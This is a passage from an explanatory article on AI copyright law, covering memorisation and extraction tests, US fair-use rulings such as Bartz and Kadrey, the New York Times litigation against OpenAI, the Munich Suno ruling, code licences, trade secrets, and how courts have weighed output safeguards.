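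This position has practical advantages. Unlike a file, which returns the same text every time, a model can produce countless texts and may be extremely unlikely to produce the protected one. If every memorised passage made the model a copy, a developer could not easily list the works its product contained. The argument is weakest for works that a model can reproduce almost completely. Researchers extracted nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B after supplying only the book's opening words and some chapter headings, so it is hard to argue that the text came from anywhere but the model.

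Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will choose a test between these positions. A model would contain a copy of a work only if someone could extract the work in a straightforward way. They call this result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law, but they think it is the likeliest outcome under current law. (Lemley has represented AI developers, including in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, and had no clients as of July 2026.)

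Whether a model counts as a copy of a book like *The Da Vinci Code* can depend on the test used. Llama 3.1 70B appears to have memorised about two-thirds of the book, all of which could count as copied under Cooper and Grimmelmann's test. Only about an eighth was extractable within realistic limits, and a judge might not consider even that straightforward to extract. The same model could therefore be a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of most other novels in its training data.

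The extraction test also leaves open whether a court should examine the hosted product or the model's parameters. Refusals and an output filter may make it difficult to extract a book from a hosted product, but someone who has the parameters can remove both. Developers of open-weight models would therefore be more exposed to liability under this test, even if their models had memorised no more than a competitor's.

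### Fair use and missing copies

US judges have so far focused on whether training is fair use. They weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, especially whether it is "transformative"; the nature of the work; how much of it the developer took; and the effect on the work's market. Copying whole books counts against the developer on the third factor, but a court may excuse it if the purpose required complete texts and the public never received them.

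In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup assumed, as the authors contended, that Anthropic's models kept compressed copies of their books. He still found that training was fair use. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies, and Alsup wrote that they would have a different case if it had. His ruling therefore gives limited support to a developer whose product does recite books. (He treated Anthropic's downloads of pirated books separately, and they led to the $1.5 billion settlement.)

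Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey* two days later. Even prompts designed to make Meta's Llama models reproduce training text yielded no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. The choice of plaintiffs may have helped Meta, because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *Harry Potter* but almost none of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey.

Chhabria stressed that the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought a model could harm authors without copying a sentence, by flooding the market with competing books, an idea known as market dilution. Judge Alsup rejected a similar argument in *Bartz*. A third court had already ruled against a developer, Ross Intelligence. It found that Ross's use of Thomson Reuters' case summaries to build a legal research tool was not fair use, mainly because Ross was creating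 a substitute, as Lemley and Cooper note.

The Munich judges used both 2025 US fair-use rulings, *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, against Suno. They reasoned that the US judges had approved training in cases without proof of substantial copying in outputs, whereas GEMA had presented outputs that were recognisable copies. This is a reasonable reading of the rulings, but US courts are free to disagree with it.

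### The *New York Times* litigation

OpenAI, Microsoft and five groups of news publishers asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment on 4 September 2026. Summary judgment lets a judge decide a claim without a trial when the important facts are undisputed. The publishers are suing over 10.8 million works. According to PPC Land, OpenAI says the publishers' own experts contend that it trained on only 6.3 million of them, and argues that there is no evidence it copied the rest.

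OpenAI argues in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that training had a different purpose from journalism, because it drew facts and patterns of language from articles to build a general tool. It adds that news is largely factual, that its economist found no loss of visits to the publishers' sites, and that its models almost never recite articles. It bases the last claim on the search of 20 million chats, which found about one copied passage per million. Judge Stein has already held that a summary does not infringe if it shares only facts and ideas with an article, but he refused to dismiss claims over outputs that resembled articles more closely.

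OpenAI compares its results with the Google Books case, in which a federal appeal court approved a search engine that showed readers short snippets of scanned books. The plaintiffs' experts in that case had extracted 16% of a book, while the publishers' experts extracted less than 4.4% on average from the articles that OpenAI's models partly reproduced. OpenAI's figure is lower, but it is an average, so the models may have reproduced much more of some articles.

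The publishers seek a ruling that the defendants infringed their copyright at several stages, including acquiring the articles and training on them. The *Times* and the Daily News group limit this request to articles where at least 80% of the three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. They would leave weaker matches to a jury. They also adopt the market dilution theory, calculating that OpenAI's models could write a million 500-word articles for about $6,800.

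For now, the publishers are asking for judgment on outputs only against Microsoft, because they want the court to decide first whether to penalise OpenAI over missing evidence. In July, they accused OpenAI of withholding evidence that could be central to the case, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). The first ruling may therefore decide whether training was lawful and leave much of the dispute over recitation for later.

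The US government supports the developers and told the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose them to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It argues that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. Judge Stein had not ruled by 2 November, Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

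### Code licences and trade secrets

Programmers can also sue an AI company for breaking a licence. In 2022 a group of them sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, which they said reproduced open-source code without the required notices. The trial judge let their claim for breach of licence continue. He dismissed their claim that the companies had broken a US law against removing copyright information, because Copilot's output was not identical to their code. The programmers appealed the dismissal.

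The news publishers make a similar claim about copyright notices. OpenAI answers that the software it used to extract text from web pages removed the notices along with menus and formatting, and that it did not intend to hide infringement. PPC Land reports that OpenAI's expert also reviewed 68 alleged recitations and concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. Neither point would excuse a company that had broken a licence's terms.

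Liability under trade-secret law depends on how someone obtained the information and whether they knew, or should have known, that it was secret. Fair use is no defence, and rewording a secret does not make it lawful to disclose. But a company may use the same information if it made the discovery independently. A developer that unknowingly trained on a leaked formula is in a much weaker position once the owner sends a warning, so it should act on such notices quickly.

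### What safeguards have been worth in court

Judges have treated safeguards as evidence of fair use. In the Google Books case, Google permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one page in every ten, so that nobody could piece together a whole book. The appeal court counted this in Google's favour, and its decisions bind Judge Stein. In *Bartz*, Anthropic had put filtering software between its models and the public, which helps explain why the authors alleged no copied outputs. Meta had also trained Llama to avoid reciting its training text. OpenAI now makes a similar argument about its own safeguards, which include training its models to refuse requests for old articles.

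A low rate of copying in ordinary chats supports a claim that the product does not replace newspapers, but it doesn't show what the model has memorised. A developer that relies on a filter should be able to show when the filter was switched on, what it covered and how often it failed.

Safeguards have also served as a remedy in copyright suits. Music publishers including Concord sued Anthropic in 2023 because Claude reproduced song lyrics. In January 2025 a judge approved an agreement under which Anthropic would keep its existing guardrails and apply them to new models. The publishers could report failures, which Anthropic had to investigate, and the court could resolve disputes. Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing. The agreement covered only outputs, and the publishers went on to seek a temporary ban on training with their lyrics. The judge refused it that March. Getty dropped its copyright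 claim over Stable Diffusion's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them, because the block had already given Getty the relief it sought.

Safeguards against reproduction do not protect a developer when a court treats the model itself as a copy. Suno said it had introduced a filter to stop users from entering protected lyrics. GEMA replied that the filter had not existed when it sued, and that it could prevent only recitation, not memorisation. The Munich court prohibited Suno from storing the songs in its model and from copying them in outputs. To comply with such an order, a developer has to remove the work from the model, replace the model or buy a licence.

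A filter would also not help against a claim of market dilution. If US courts accept that theory, a developer whose model never repeats a sentence could still lose a fair-use case because the model produces too many competing books or articles.
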